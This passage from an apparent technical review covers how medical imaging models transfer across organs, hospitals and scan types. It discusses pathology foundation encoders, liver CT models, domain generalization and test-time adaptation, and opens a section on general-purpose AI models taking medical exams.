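Before medical encoders became common, developers usually started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this practice in *Transfusion*. On large sets of retinal photographs and chest X-rays, networks that started from ImageNet weights did barely better than networks that started from random ones. Pretraining helped large networks more when there were only a few thousand labelled images. It also sped up training, but much of that gain remained when the researchers started from random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones. That part of the gain therefore came from the scale of the weights rather than from anything the network had learned about photographs.

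Later developers pretrained encoders on medical images, and the resulting features are clearly better. Ammeling and colleagues fitted linear probes to tell dividing cells from look-alikes. On new images of the same tumour type, the AUROC was 0.63 and 0.68 for two ImageNet encoders, and 0.76 to 0.79 for six encoders pretrained on tissue slides. A small general-purpose encoder, trained on web images by self-supervision, scored 0.65.

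Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, provides a closer comparison, because two of the eight encoders tested, CLIP and PLIP, are the same size and both learned from images with text. CLIP learned from general web images and PLIP from pathology images posted on Twitter. Koyun trained probes to detect tumour in lymph nodes at one hospital and tested them at others. The probes' average AUROC was 0.85 with CLIP and 0.97 with PLIP.

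These results don't contradict those of Raghu and colleagues, who retrained the whole network on many labelled images. When Ammeling and colleagues did the same with a network that started from ImageNet weights, it scored 0.87 on the familiar tumour type, higher than any of the probes.

### Cells from organs absent from training

*CytoFormer* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to organs missing from a stage of training. Its encoder identifies the type of a single cell, such as a tumour cell or a lymphocyte (a kind of immune cell), from a small image centred on it. Pathologists can't label millions of cells by hand, so the researchers used slices of tissue in which laboratories had measured gene activity cell by cell. They inferred each cell's type from this activity and attached the label to the same cell in a stained image of the slice. This gave them 15.4 million labelled cells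 of 23 types from 16 organs.

For the transfer test, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier for each organ on cells that pathologists had labelled. The largest test collection covers 19 organs. Nine of them, including the bladder, stomach and thyroid, were absent from CytoFormer's training data. CytoFormer did better than six other pathology encoders on all nine, by about the same margin as on the organs in its training data. Across all 19 organs, its F1 score, averaged over four broad cell types, was 79.3 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for the next best encoder.

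The nine organs may not have been entirely new to CytoFormer. It started from the weights of UNI2-h, an encoder pretrained on tissue slides that may have included bladders and stomachs. But UNI2-h was also one of the six encoders CytoFormer was compared with, so the gap between the two measures what the additional training on cells from 16 organs contributed. That gap averaged at least nine points. Some of the gain may come from CytoFormer's training on close-ups. All the encoders were given images 56 micrometres wide, the size CytoFormer had trained on, whereas the others had trained on general patches of tissue.

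CytoFormer's pretrained features transfer to a new organ, but its classifiers cover only the 16 organs it was trained on, so it could classify bladder cells only after the researchers supplied labelled ones. Its lead also shrank to 1.3 points (83.5 against 82.2) when they fine-tuned every encoder on the target cells.

Good features can still reduce the number of labels a model needs. In a slice of bowel cancer, the researchers looked for normal lining cells beside tumour cells that closely resemble them. With 200 labelled cells, CytoFormer's F1 score was 0.80 and UNI2-h's was 0.67. With 1,844, the scores were 0.82 and 0.69, so the gap did not narrow. But CytoFormer's training data included the colon, so we can't infer from this result how few labels a new organ would need.

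### Dividing cells in other types of tumour

Ammeling and colleagues used no labels from the new domain. They studied mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. Pathologists count these to judge how aggressive a tumour is, and other cells can look very similar. The data contained 11,051 mitotic figures and 9,501 look-alikes from five tumour types: human breast cancer, human neuroendocrine tumours, canine lymphoma, canine lung cancer and canine mast cell tumours. The researchers trained a model on one tumour type at a time, then tested it unchanged on the other four.

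| AUROC | Same tumour type | Other tumour types |
|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet encoders, linear probe | 0.63–0.68 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Six pathology encoders, linear probe | 0.76–0.79 | 0.61–0.66 |
| ResNet-50, fully retrained from ImageNet weights | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Six pathology encoders, lightly fine-tuned | 0.81–0.90 | 0.76–0.88 |

The probes transferred poorly. A probe can only weight the features it receives, and weights that separated the cells in one tumour type evidently worked much less well in another. Light fine-tuning, which adds small trainable corrections to the encoder's weights, did much better, even though it used labelled cells only from the original tumour type. The AUROC of the best model, H-optimus-0, fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, so the weights themselves transferred, which is the strongest kind of transfer.

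The comparison with the probes is not quite fair, because the researchers randomly varied the images' colour, sharpness and orientation during fine-tuning but not for the probes. This variation could make a model less sensitive to a change of laboratory. It can't explain the whole improvement, because the ResNet-50 was fine-tuned with the same variation and still fell to 0.74.

The tumour types also differed in species, laboratory and sometimes scanner, so a failure to transfer may not be due to the organ. *Lost in Translation* (Arora, 2026) reports a smaller gain within one species. Training on a few images of canine breast cancer raised the AUROC for canine mast cell tumours from 0.57 to 0.66.

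### A genetic marker in the colon and the stomach

Dividing cells look broadly similar in many tissues, but the visible effects of a genetic defect may depend more on the organ. *Conserved Immune Topology Improves Pathology Foundation Model Generalization for Cross-Cancer MSI-H Prediction* (Raju, 2026) studies microsatellite instability, a marker of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors decide whether to use immunotherapy. Laboratory tests normally detect it, but it also leaves traces in the tissue.

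Raju cut each slide into tiles, computed their features with a frozen encoder and trained a network to combine the tiles into one prediction per patient. After training on 301 patients with colon cancer, the best of three such networks had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out colon patients. On 308 patients with stomach cancer, the same network scored 0.66 without retraining, and the other two scored 0.57 and 0.62. Some of this drop may be because the task is harder in stomach cancer, since models trained on stomach cancer itself reach only about 0.80.

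Tumours with this marker tend to attract immune cells in both organs. Raju therefore gave the network ten more numbers per tile, describing where immune tissue clusters, how dense it is, whether it lies near the tumour's edge and how far it mixes with the tumour. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.72 for transfer from colon to stomach cancer, and from 0.75 to 0.79 for transfer from stomach to colon.

The size of the gain on stomach cancer is uncertain because only 54 of those patients had the marker, and Raju's interval for the gain is 0.01 to 0.10. It is also unclear whether the numbers describe immune tissue. The method sorts tiles into 50 groups by their features and treats the 15 most uniform groups as immune tissue, and no pathologist checked the result. If the explanation is right, it was the developer who recognised what the two organs have in common, much as radiologists wrote the definitions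 of liver diseases described in the previous section.

### When the labels ask different questions

Koyun also tested transfer between organs, and the results look much worse. Koyun trained a linear probe on one collection of tissue images, then used it without retraining to classify another. The table shows the range of AUROC across the eight encoders.

| Counts as positive in training | Counts as positive in the test | AUROC |
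|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a lymph node | Precancerous type of bowel polyp | 0.44–0.65 |
| Precancerous type of bowel polyp | Tumour in a lymph node | 0.43–0.70 |
| Bowel cancer | Breast cancer, invasive or confined to the ducts | 0.43–0.66 |
| Breast cancer, invasive or confined to the ducts | Bowel cancer | 0.24–0.75 |

In the first two rows, the training labels and the test labels distinguish different things. The polyp collection separates precancerous polyps from a harmless kind, and neither is cancer. Even a probe that detected lymph-node tumours perfectly could not be expected to rank one kind of polyp above the other, so an AUROC of 0.5 would not be a fault.

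The questions in the last two rows are more alike, since both concern cancer, but the comparison groups differ. Negative images in the breast collection include benign and precancerous growths, while those in the bowel collection include tissue such as muscle and fat. A probe could learn to separate cancer from benign growths without learning to separate it from muscle.

The AUROC of 0.24 is far below chance. The probe ranked bowel tissue without cancer above bowel cancer in 76% of pairs, so the encoder's features did distinguish the two groups, but the weights learned from breast tissue ranked them in the wrong order. A probe trained on labelled bowel tissue, using the same encoder, separated the nine tissue types in that collection with an AUROC of 0.999. The encoder's features were useful in both organs, and only the probe's weights failed to transfer.

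More training labels can make such a failure worse. Koyun measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are right. When probes on an encoder called UNI were trained on polyps and tested on lymph nodes, increasing the training set from 18 to 1,849 images raised this error from 0.23 to 0.44. The extra labels made the probes more confident in applying a distinction learned from polyps that was wrong for lymph nodes.

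When Koyun kept the question fixed and changed only the hospital, the eight encoders had average AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996. But every image in that experiment came from lymph nodes. PRISM never changes the organ while keeping the question the same, so we can't tell from it how much of the failure between collections is due to the organ.

### Liver tumours on CT

A study of abdominal CT scans directly compares transferring a model's weights with transferring its features, though only within one organ. In *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested two pretrained models on 517 patients from a hospital in Beijing. Each patient had one of four kinds of liver tumour: hepatocellular carcinoma, bile duct cancer, a metastasis or a haemangioma. RADAR was trained on about 400,000 scans from another Chinese hospital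 and gives scores for 146 findings. Merlin was trained on 15,331 scans from one medical centre, together with reports and diagnosis codes, and gives probabilities for 1,692 codes.

The researchers first took the highest-scoring tumour among each model's existing outputs as its answer. RADAR was right for 54.4% of patients. It also labelled 31% of the malignant tumours as haemangioma, which is benign. Merlin has no code for a liver haemangioma, so the researchers left those patients out. Merlin was right for 45.6% of the rest, fewer than the 52% it would have got by always answering "metastasis".

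They then trained linear probes on the models' features. With scans from the same phase after the dye injection, accuracy rose by 21.7 percentage points for RADAR and 16.9 for Merlin. With scans from all four phases, accuracy on the four tumour types reached 79.9% for RADAR and 60.9% for Merlin. RADAR mistook only 1% of malignant tumours for haemangiomas.

RADAR's training may partly explain why its own outputs were so poor. It scores each finding separately, so nothing in training makes a score for haemangioma comparable with a score for metastasis. If the haemangioma score ran too high in everyone, it would often be the highest. But a constant excess would not change that score's AUROC, which was only 0.61, compared with 0.995 for the four-phase probe. The existing score also ranked patients badly, although the features contained enough information to rank them almost perfectly.

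That information may not all concern the tumour. All 115 patients with metastases from breast cancer were women, compared with 20% of those with hepatocellular carcinoma, and 66% of the patients with hepatocellular carcinoma had a scarred liver. A probe could use sex or scarring as a clue. Even on scans taken before dye was injected, RADAR's probe picked the right diagnosis out of five (counting metastases from the breast and bowel separately) in 61% of cases, against 71% with all four phases. Radiologists rely heavily on how a tumour takes up the dye, so the probe was probably using other evidence as well. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out shortcuts.

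Each probe learned from about 410 labelled patients at the same hospital that supplied the test cases, so it might do worse at other hospitals. Both models had also trained on abdominal scans, so the liver was familiar and the study did not test transfer to a new organ. The study is still good evidence that features can transfer to a new hospital when a model's own outputs do not.

### Hospital and staining signatures

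Pretraining can also lead an encoder to record where an image came from. Two crops of the same slide share staining and a scanner, so an encoder trained to match them can rely partly on colour or sharpness. Altering the colours makes this harder but rarely removes every trace of the source. Training on images paired with reports may have a similar effect, because each hospital has its own machines and writing habits.

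In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) checked whether the images with the most similar features tended to share a tissue class or a hospital. All ten encoders they tested represented the hospital strongly, and only one represented tissue class more strongly, by a small margin.

A signature of this kind can do harm without affecting AUROC. If a hospital's stain shifts the features of all its images by the same amount, a linear probe adds the same constant to every score. The ranking stays the same, but some tumours may now score below a threshold chosen at another hospital and be missed.

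Koyun's hospital experiment fits this account. Calibration error varied about twice as much with the hospital that supplied the test images as with the one that supplied the training images (standard deviations of 0.043 and 0.020). AUROC hardly varied with either.

That experiment did not test for a more serious danger, because half of the images from every hospital showed a tumour. When disease rates differ between hospitals, a probe trained on several of them can use each hospital's signature as a shortcut for predicting disease, as the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues did.

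Signatures also make it harder to measure transfer between organs. Raju tested the colon model on 105 patients with the same cancer from another institution, and the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. That fall is more than half the one seen on stomach cancer, even though the organ was the same. We can't subtract one fall from the other, because the stomach slides came from the same multi-hospital project as the training slides and may have differed less from them in staining. But when a model fails on a new organ, part of the reason may be that the slides were prepared in a different laboratory.

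### Has larger scale helped?

The mitosis experiment allows a rough comparison of six pathology encoders. The last two columns give the AUROC on tumour types absent from the labelled training data.

| Encoder | Weights (millions) | Slides in pretraining | Linear probe | Lightly fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 86 | 6,093 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| UNI | 304 | 100,000 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Virchow | 632 | 1.5 million | 0.66 | 0.82 |
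| Virchow2 | 632 | 3.1 million | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,000 | 170,000 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Larger encoders generally did better after fine-tuning, but the probes stopped improving at 0.66. The number of training slides alone predicts performance poorly, since Prov-GigaPath did better than Virchow with about a ninth as many slides. Virchow2 is the same size as Virchow but was trained on twice as many slides, at four magnifications instead of one, so variety may have mattered as much as quantity.

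Model size alone did not improve transfer. When Ammeling and colleagues fully retrained vision transformers that started from ImageNet weights, the smallest scored 0.76 on other tumour types and the largest scored 0.75. In Koyun's tests of transfer between hospitals, UNI had an average AUROC of 0.994 and H-optimus-0, which is more than three times as large, had 0.992, though that task leaves little room for improvement.

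On CT, RADAR's features were much better than Merlin's. RADAR had trained on about 26 times as many scans, and its features describe the liver specifically, while Merlin's summarise the whole abdomen. Yamagishi and colleagues could not separate the effects of these two differences.

None of these comparisons changes only the scale, and none removes an organ from every stage of pretraining. To learn whether scale helps with a new organ, developers would have to exclude every image of one organ, train encoders of several sizes on the same remaining images, and compare their probes on the excluded organ.

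## What adaptation to new data can repair

When a finished model does worse on a hospital's patients than on the developer's, how much of the lost performance the hospital can recover depends on what data are available from the new domain. A developer can prepare a model for unknown hospitals without any data from them. A hospital with unlabelled images can correct some differences between its images and the developer's, and one with labelled images can train the model further.

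### Varied training images

The simplest preparation is augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. A developer might vary the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each chest X-ray while keeping its label. A clue that changes at random from copy to copy stops predicting the label, so training no longer favours it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal". Augmentation helps if the alterations resemble the real differences between hospitals and leave the signs of disease intact. Varying brightness prepares a model for a machine that produces darker images, but on CT, where brightness measures density, it could also remove a finding.

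Pathology images from different laboratories often differ mainly in stain colour, which is easy to imitate. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared many methods on images of possible dividing cells, in 1,260 training runs, and tested each model on a domain left out of its training. Simply varying the stain colours at random during training improved performance considerably.

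### Invariance across hospitals

Augmentation requires the developer to guess what will vary. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed inferring this from the differences between several training hospitals. The method looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal at every training hospital.

Suppose the scanner mark from the earlier example appears on 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones at hospital A, while the corresponding figures at hospital B are 70% and 30%. The best weight for the mark is then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 at A and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 at B. The lesion sign appears in 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones at both hospitals, so its best weight is 1.73 at both. An encoder that keeps both clues fails the requirement because A and B would need different final classifiers, but one that drops the mark meets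 it.

This works only if the mark's link to disease differs between the training hospitals. Otherwise, IRM would not penalize a classifier for using it. IRM can also reject a true sign if the disease is more common at one hospital than at the other. The example assumes that half of the patients at each hospital are sick. If only 10% were sick at B, a patient with the lesion sign would have an 85% chance of disease at A and a 39% chance at B, so even without the mark no single classifier would be best at both.

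In practice, IRM replaces refitting the classifier at each hospital with a penalty that grows when some hospital's error could be reduced by multiplying all the model's scores by a constant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this version can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and can then do worse on new domains than ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can keep the penalty small and match the invariant solution on almost all training cases, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in a domain far from the training ones. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that results may also be weak because such penalties raise the error on the training domains, and this extra error carries over to new ones.

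### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test called DomainBed to compare IRM and seven other special methods with ordinary training. They used seven collections of photographs, drawings and handwritten digits, gave every method the same networks and amount of tuning, and trained 45,900 networks in all. On domains left out of training, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best special method 67.2%. The researchers tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average with any of them.

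A better training method may be hard to use if choosing its settings requires labelled images from the new domain. This was the case for IRM on a collection of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When the researchers chose the settings on images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used held-out images from the training domains instead, both methods scored about 52%.

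Recent papers still compare new methods with these older ones. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training scored 85.5%, IRM scored 83.5%, and CORAL, which matches the average and spread of features across domains, scored 86.2%. These figures come from earlier studies, so they are not new evidence.

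The medical results are mixed. Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026), in *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, compare methods for grading diabetic eye disease on four collections of retinal photographs, leaving out each collection in turn. Ordinary training averaged 63% and four special methods averaged between 60% and 65%, with no statistically significant gains. With only four collections, though, a real gain of two or three points would be easy to miss. The researchers' own method averaged 76%, but it also used a large pretrained model and written expert knowledge, so the higher score can't be credited to the training method alone. By contrast, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025), which introduces a variant of IRM, reports that IRM and a related method clearly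 beat ordinary training on a retinal benchmark.

On the Camelyon17 tissue images, results vary so much between training runs that a small gain is weak evidence that a method is better. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracies at a new hospital of 71% to 76% for IRM and three similar methods, with spreads of 6.5 to 9.3 points. The paper's own method adds strong noise to regions that a second network scores as unimportant. Accuracy was 81% to 82% with the noise and 75% to 80% for the same training procedure without it.

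### Larger changes in the image

Special methods have helped more when the type of scan changes. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) tested them on six segmentation tasks. The table gives the Dice score in the new domain. Every column already includes strong standard augmentation.

| Task and change | Ordinary training | Random filters | Random filters and mixing | MaskGen |
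|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 0.574 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.675 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 0.246 | 0.179 | 0.376 | 0.478 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI setting | 0.389 | 0.299 | 0.447 | 0.462 |
| Abdomen, new MRI setting | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.460 |
| Heart, mild to severe disease | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.647 | 0.658 |
| Prostate MRI, new hospitals | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.841 | 0.847 |

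Random filters change how bright each tissue looks but mostly preserve its shape. They lowered the score on three of the six tasks when used alone but raised it on all six when combined with spatial mixing. The combined method's gain was as much as 0.25 when the MRI setting changed, but only about 0.01 at new hospitals using the same type of scan. The small gain at new hospitals is consistent with DomainBed's results.

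MaskGen, the researchers' own method, gives the segmentation network both the image and the features of a frozen encoder. The encoder was trained on synthetic scans to produce similar features regardless of the scanner or type of scan. Such a network tends to rely on the image, so the training procedure blanks some of the inputs at random. The benefit was greatest when labelled cases were scarce. After training on CT scans of five patients, MaskGen had a Dice score of 0.534 for abdominal organs on MRI, compared with 0.054 for ordinary training.

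Diaz and colleagues argue that a model should not use the stable features alone, because they leave out useful information. They prove that in any single domain, the best rule using both stable and unstable features beats the best rule using only the stable ones. But the best rule can differ between domains, so the proof does not show that a combined rule learned in one domain will beat a stable-features rule in another. The evidence for MaskGen is therefore its measured results. In the scanner example, using the mark along with the lesion sign improved diagnosis at the training hospital but worsened it where the mark was random.

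### Correcting prevalence and brightness

A hospital with unlabelled images can re-estimate how common a disease is among its patients. If a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the prevalence is π, the share of all patients it flags is

q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.1) / 0.8

At the screening clinic described earlier, the model flagged 116 of 1,000 people. From this, the formula gives the correct prevalence of 2%. The clinic can then adjust the model's probabilities as before, so an output of 0.7 becomes 0.1.

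The estimate is imprecise when a disease is rare. With 1,000 people, its margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself. The estimate also assumes that the model responds to sick patients and to healthy patients as it did before. If the clinic's scanner doubled the false alarm rate to 20%, the model would flag 214 people and the formula would give a prevalence of 14%. Adjusting for that prevalence would change an output of 0.7 to nearly 0.5, about five times too high.

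Matching the average brightness or colour of images from two hospitals can correct for differences between their machines. Suppose healthy lungs have a brightness of 40 and lungs with pneumonia 60, and the model classifies anything above 50 as pneumonia. At the first hospital 20% of patients are sick, so the average is 44. A second hospital has the same share of sick patients, but its machine makes every image 25 units darker, so the model misses every case. Adding 25 to each image raises the average there from 19 to 44 and restores the model's original accuracy.

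Matching the averages assumes that they differ because of the machines, not the patients. If a third hospital has the same machine as the first, but 80% of its patients have pneumonia, its average is 56. Matching would subtract 12 from every image, leaving lungs with pneumonia at 48, below the cutoff. The corrected model would miss every case of pneumonia at this hospital, although the uncorrected model diagnosed every patient correctly.

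### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model's weights or internal settings using the unlabelled images it is about to diagnose. A common version makes the model's outputs more decisive. It lowers their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a yes/no output p is

H = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy H of the output probability p is highest at p = 0.5. The derivative of H with respect to the raw score z is −z p(1 − p), so lowering H pushes positive scores up and negative ones down. An output of 0.6 moves towards 1 and an output of 0.4 towards 0, whatever the correct answer is. This helps if most uncertain cases are already on the correct side of 0.5, but otherwise the model becomes more confident in its errors. A segmentation model can also reach low entropy by confidently marking nothing.

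To limit such damage, the widely used method TENT adjusts only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its average and spread. It recalculates these averages on the new images, so when a batch contains an unusual share of sick patients, it can fail in the same way as matching brightness. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* that with small batches or large shifts, lowering entropy tends to produce overconfidence and errors that build up as the model keeps adapting.

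One benchmark compared 20 methods on seven types of medical image. In one test, the data shifted from 1,350 cases in a large collection of brain tumour scans to 60 cases from sub-Saharan Africa. No family of methods was best in every test. Methods that change the image's appearance were more stable when the shift was mild, and several methods performed much worse when the hospital or device differed greatly.

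Diaz and colleagues also applied entropy minimisation to their ordinarily trained models. The Dice score for abdominal organs on MRI rose from 0.574 to 0.647. Scores on the other five tasks rose by at most 0.024, and two of them did not improve. Across all six tasks, adaptation added about 0.02 on average, while training with random filters and mixing added about 0.09 without using any images from the new domain.

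### A few labelled cases

A hospital with labelled cases can check the model against the correct answers. The smallest repair is to move the cutoff above which the model reports a disease. This assumes that the model still tends to score sick patients higher than healthy ones. Even with only one number to adjust, a cutoff that catches 18 of 20 labelled sick patients could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to about 85% to 93%.

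A linear probe can repair a bad ranking if the features contain the necessary information. For the liver model RADAR, about 410 labelled patients were enough to raise accuracy by 22 percentage points. But a probe on a thousand features has a thousand weights, so when trained on only 50 scans it can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on those 50 scans therefore doesn't show whether it will work on others. Developers penalise large weights to limit this problem, and they test the probe on scans that weren't used to train it.

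Full fine-tuning can also change the features, but it requires adjusting millions of weights. The cell and tissue studies in the previous section suggest that this is worthwhile when the existing features are poorly suited to the new data. More labelled cells barely improved a probe on CytoFormer's features, which were already suited to cells. But for dividing cells, a probe on features learned from everyday photographs did far worse than a fully retrained network.

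Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on the kind of data it was first trained on. In the brightness example, healthy lungs at the second hospital have a brightness of 15, and lungs with pneumonia have a brightness of 35. Fine-tuning on these images alone would move the cutoff from 50 to about 25, which is correct for that hospital. But healthy lungs at the first hospital have a brightness of 40, so the model would now classify all of them as pneumonia. Fine-tuning would not correct this error because the new training data includes no images from the first hospital.

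A linear probe avoids forgetting because the encoder stays the same, and the hospital can keep the old final classifier beside the new one. Light fine-tuning stores its corrections separately from the original weights, so the hospital can remove them. With either method, someone has to choose the right version for each patient. If one model has to serve both hospitals, developers can mix cases from the first hospital into the new training data, so that training penalizes errors on those cases again.

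### Harm from adding a second hospital

Combining data from different hospitals can create a new shortcut. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models on four large collections of chest X-rays, first singly and then in pairs, to predict one of nine labels. They tested each model on both hospitals in the pair and divided the patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%.

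Their explanation is the same shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, in which a model identifies the hospital an X-ray came from and predicts a disease more readily where it is more common. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in the NIH collection, so the odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high in MIMIC. A network could separate some of the collections almost perfectly using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of each X-ray. A model trained on both can therefore give an NIH patient lower odds of pneumonia than a MIMIC patient whose lungs look the same, and will miss more of the sick patients at the NIH.

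In 37 of the 47 cases with a loss, accuracy rose for patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Adding a hospital's data almost always helped in diagnosing an enlarged heart, which is easier to see, but rarely helped in diagnosing pneumonia.

Part of this effect may be useful, because lowering the odds for NIH patients can reduce the total number of errors there. A hospital might make the same prevalence correction on purpose. The correction still counts as harm under worst-group accuracy, which gives the few sick patients as much weight as the many healthy ones. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, so a lower cutoff might detect many of the patients the model missed. But a hospital that later changes scanners could lose the correction or have it applied to the wrong patients.

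Compton and colleagues also tried removing healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the prevalences matched. This improved 45 of the 47 cases, but training on both hospitals then beat training on one in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

### A new organ with the same recipe

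If developers have a full labelled dataset from the new domain, they can train a new model instead of transferring the old one. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 competition, tested how well this works. Teams developed a method on seven tasks, including tumours of the brain, liver and lung. The organisers then released three new tasks, on the colon, the spleen, and the liver's blood vessels and tumours. Teams had to apply their methods to these without adjusting them by hand.

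The winner was nnU-Net, the segmentation network described earlier. It measures properties of a new dataset, such as scan size, resolution and brightness, uses fixed rules to set the network's depth and other details, and then trains the network from random weights. This method worked on organs its developers had not prepared for, but each new task came with 41 to 303 labelled scans. nnU-Net reused no weights from one organ for another, so this was only the weakest kind of transfer defined in the first section.

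The weights of such a model can still transfer poorly to a new type of scan. When Diaz and colleagues trained nnU-Net with its default settings on CT scans and tested it on MRI, its Dice score was 0.480 for abdominal organs and 0.137 for brain vessels. Both scores were lower than those from the researchers' own ordinary training.

### A heart model tested fifteen years later

New labels help only if they cover the kinds of patients the model will be used on. In *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026) describe a model from Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic for detecting narrowed heart arteries from electrical recordings made during exercise. They trained it on 1,000 patients from 2010, with labels from angiography, an X-ray of the arteries. On 200 other patients from 2010, 79% of its positive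 results and 82% of its negative results were correct. On 92 patients from 2025, the figures were 46% and 49%.

If a model's answers are unrelated to the disease, the share of positive results that are right equals the prevalence, and the share of negative results that are right equals one minus the prevalence, so the two add up to 100%. Here they add up to 95%, so the model was no better than guessing on these patients. A change in prevalence alone could not have caused this, because it would raise one figure while lowering the other.

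The researchers blame a change in referrals. Before 2012, doctors sent patients for angiography only if the recording showed ST depression, a dip in one part of the trace. Patients with narrowed arteries but no dip therefore had no label and were missing from the training data. After 2012, more of them had angiography. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. If all the training patients had the dip, the dip could not have separated the sick from the healthy, so the model must have used something else that also failed in 2025. Testing the model separately on patients with and without the dip would help show whether the change in referrals fully explains the failure.

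Models the team redesigned with expert advice did much better on 92 patients from 2025. The best version used five of the twelve recording channels and only the period of greatest exertion, and 75% of its positive results and 76% of its negative results were correct. But a version that used all the channels and stages of exercise was almost as good, at 71.5% and 72%. The experts' choice of channels and stages therefore explains little of the improvement over the first model.

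Expert rules helped more clearly in the team's second trial, which located the source of epileptic seizures from brain scans. After training at a hospital in Phoenix, the best network alone was right for about 20 of 31 patients in North Carolina, expert rules alone for 26, and a combination for 28. With the hospitals reversed, the rules alone were right for only half of the 52 patients in Phoenix, and the combination for three-quarters. Banerjee and colleagues note that writing such rules takes much manual work and that experts often disagree. They also found that many differences between hospitals are hard to anticipate unless engineers and clinicians work together from the start.

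## How general-purpose AI models handle unfamiliar cases

The heart and seizure models in the previous section each did one job, and adapting them to new patients took new labels, expert rules or a redesign. People now also show medical images and case histories to general-purpose AI models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, usually without training them further. Each is built around a large language model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. An encoder typically converts images into features, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. The model produces text rather than scoring each disease on a fixed list, so it can name any disease mentioned in its training text, such as a lung tumour or a kidney stone.

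### What counts as unfamiliar

For the chest classifier, an image is out-of-distribution if it comes from outside the first hospital. This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its training text includes articles and textbook chapters on every organ, along with reports of very rare diseases. Outsiders also usually can't check which cases the text contains.

Researchers have to use substitutes for cases known to be unfamiliar to a model. They can test it on cases that are private or more recent than the model, which keeps those cases out of its training data, but it may still have trained on similar ones. They can also write cases that go against common patterns in medical texts, though nobody can measure how rare a pattern is without the training data. Abstract puzzles avoid both problems because their designers invent the rules, but such puzzles are far removed from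 medicine.

A disease can also be familiar to a model from text but unfamiliar in images. A language model may have learned from liver guidelines that hepatocellular carcinoma loses contrast dye early ("washout"). But it can recognise washout on a CT scan only if its image features capture this pattern and training has connected those features with the word.

Exam results are consistent with such a gap. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the Spanish entrance exams of January 2026 for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models came out in 2025, so they are unlikely to have trained on the questions. The best model answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. But the odds of a correct answer were only about a third as high on questions with an image, even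 when the models received the image. For example, a model that answered 95% of the other questions correctly would answer about 86% of the image questions correctly. The image questions may also have been harder in other ways.

Questions that were hard for the models were often not hard for people, and the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty was only 0.40. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón therefore caution against treating a model's score as the same evidence of competence as a human candidate's score.

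### Puzzles with a new rule

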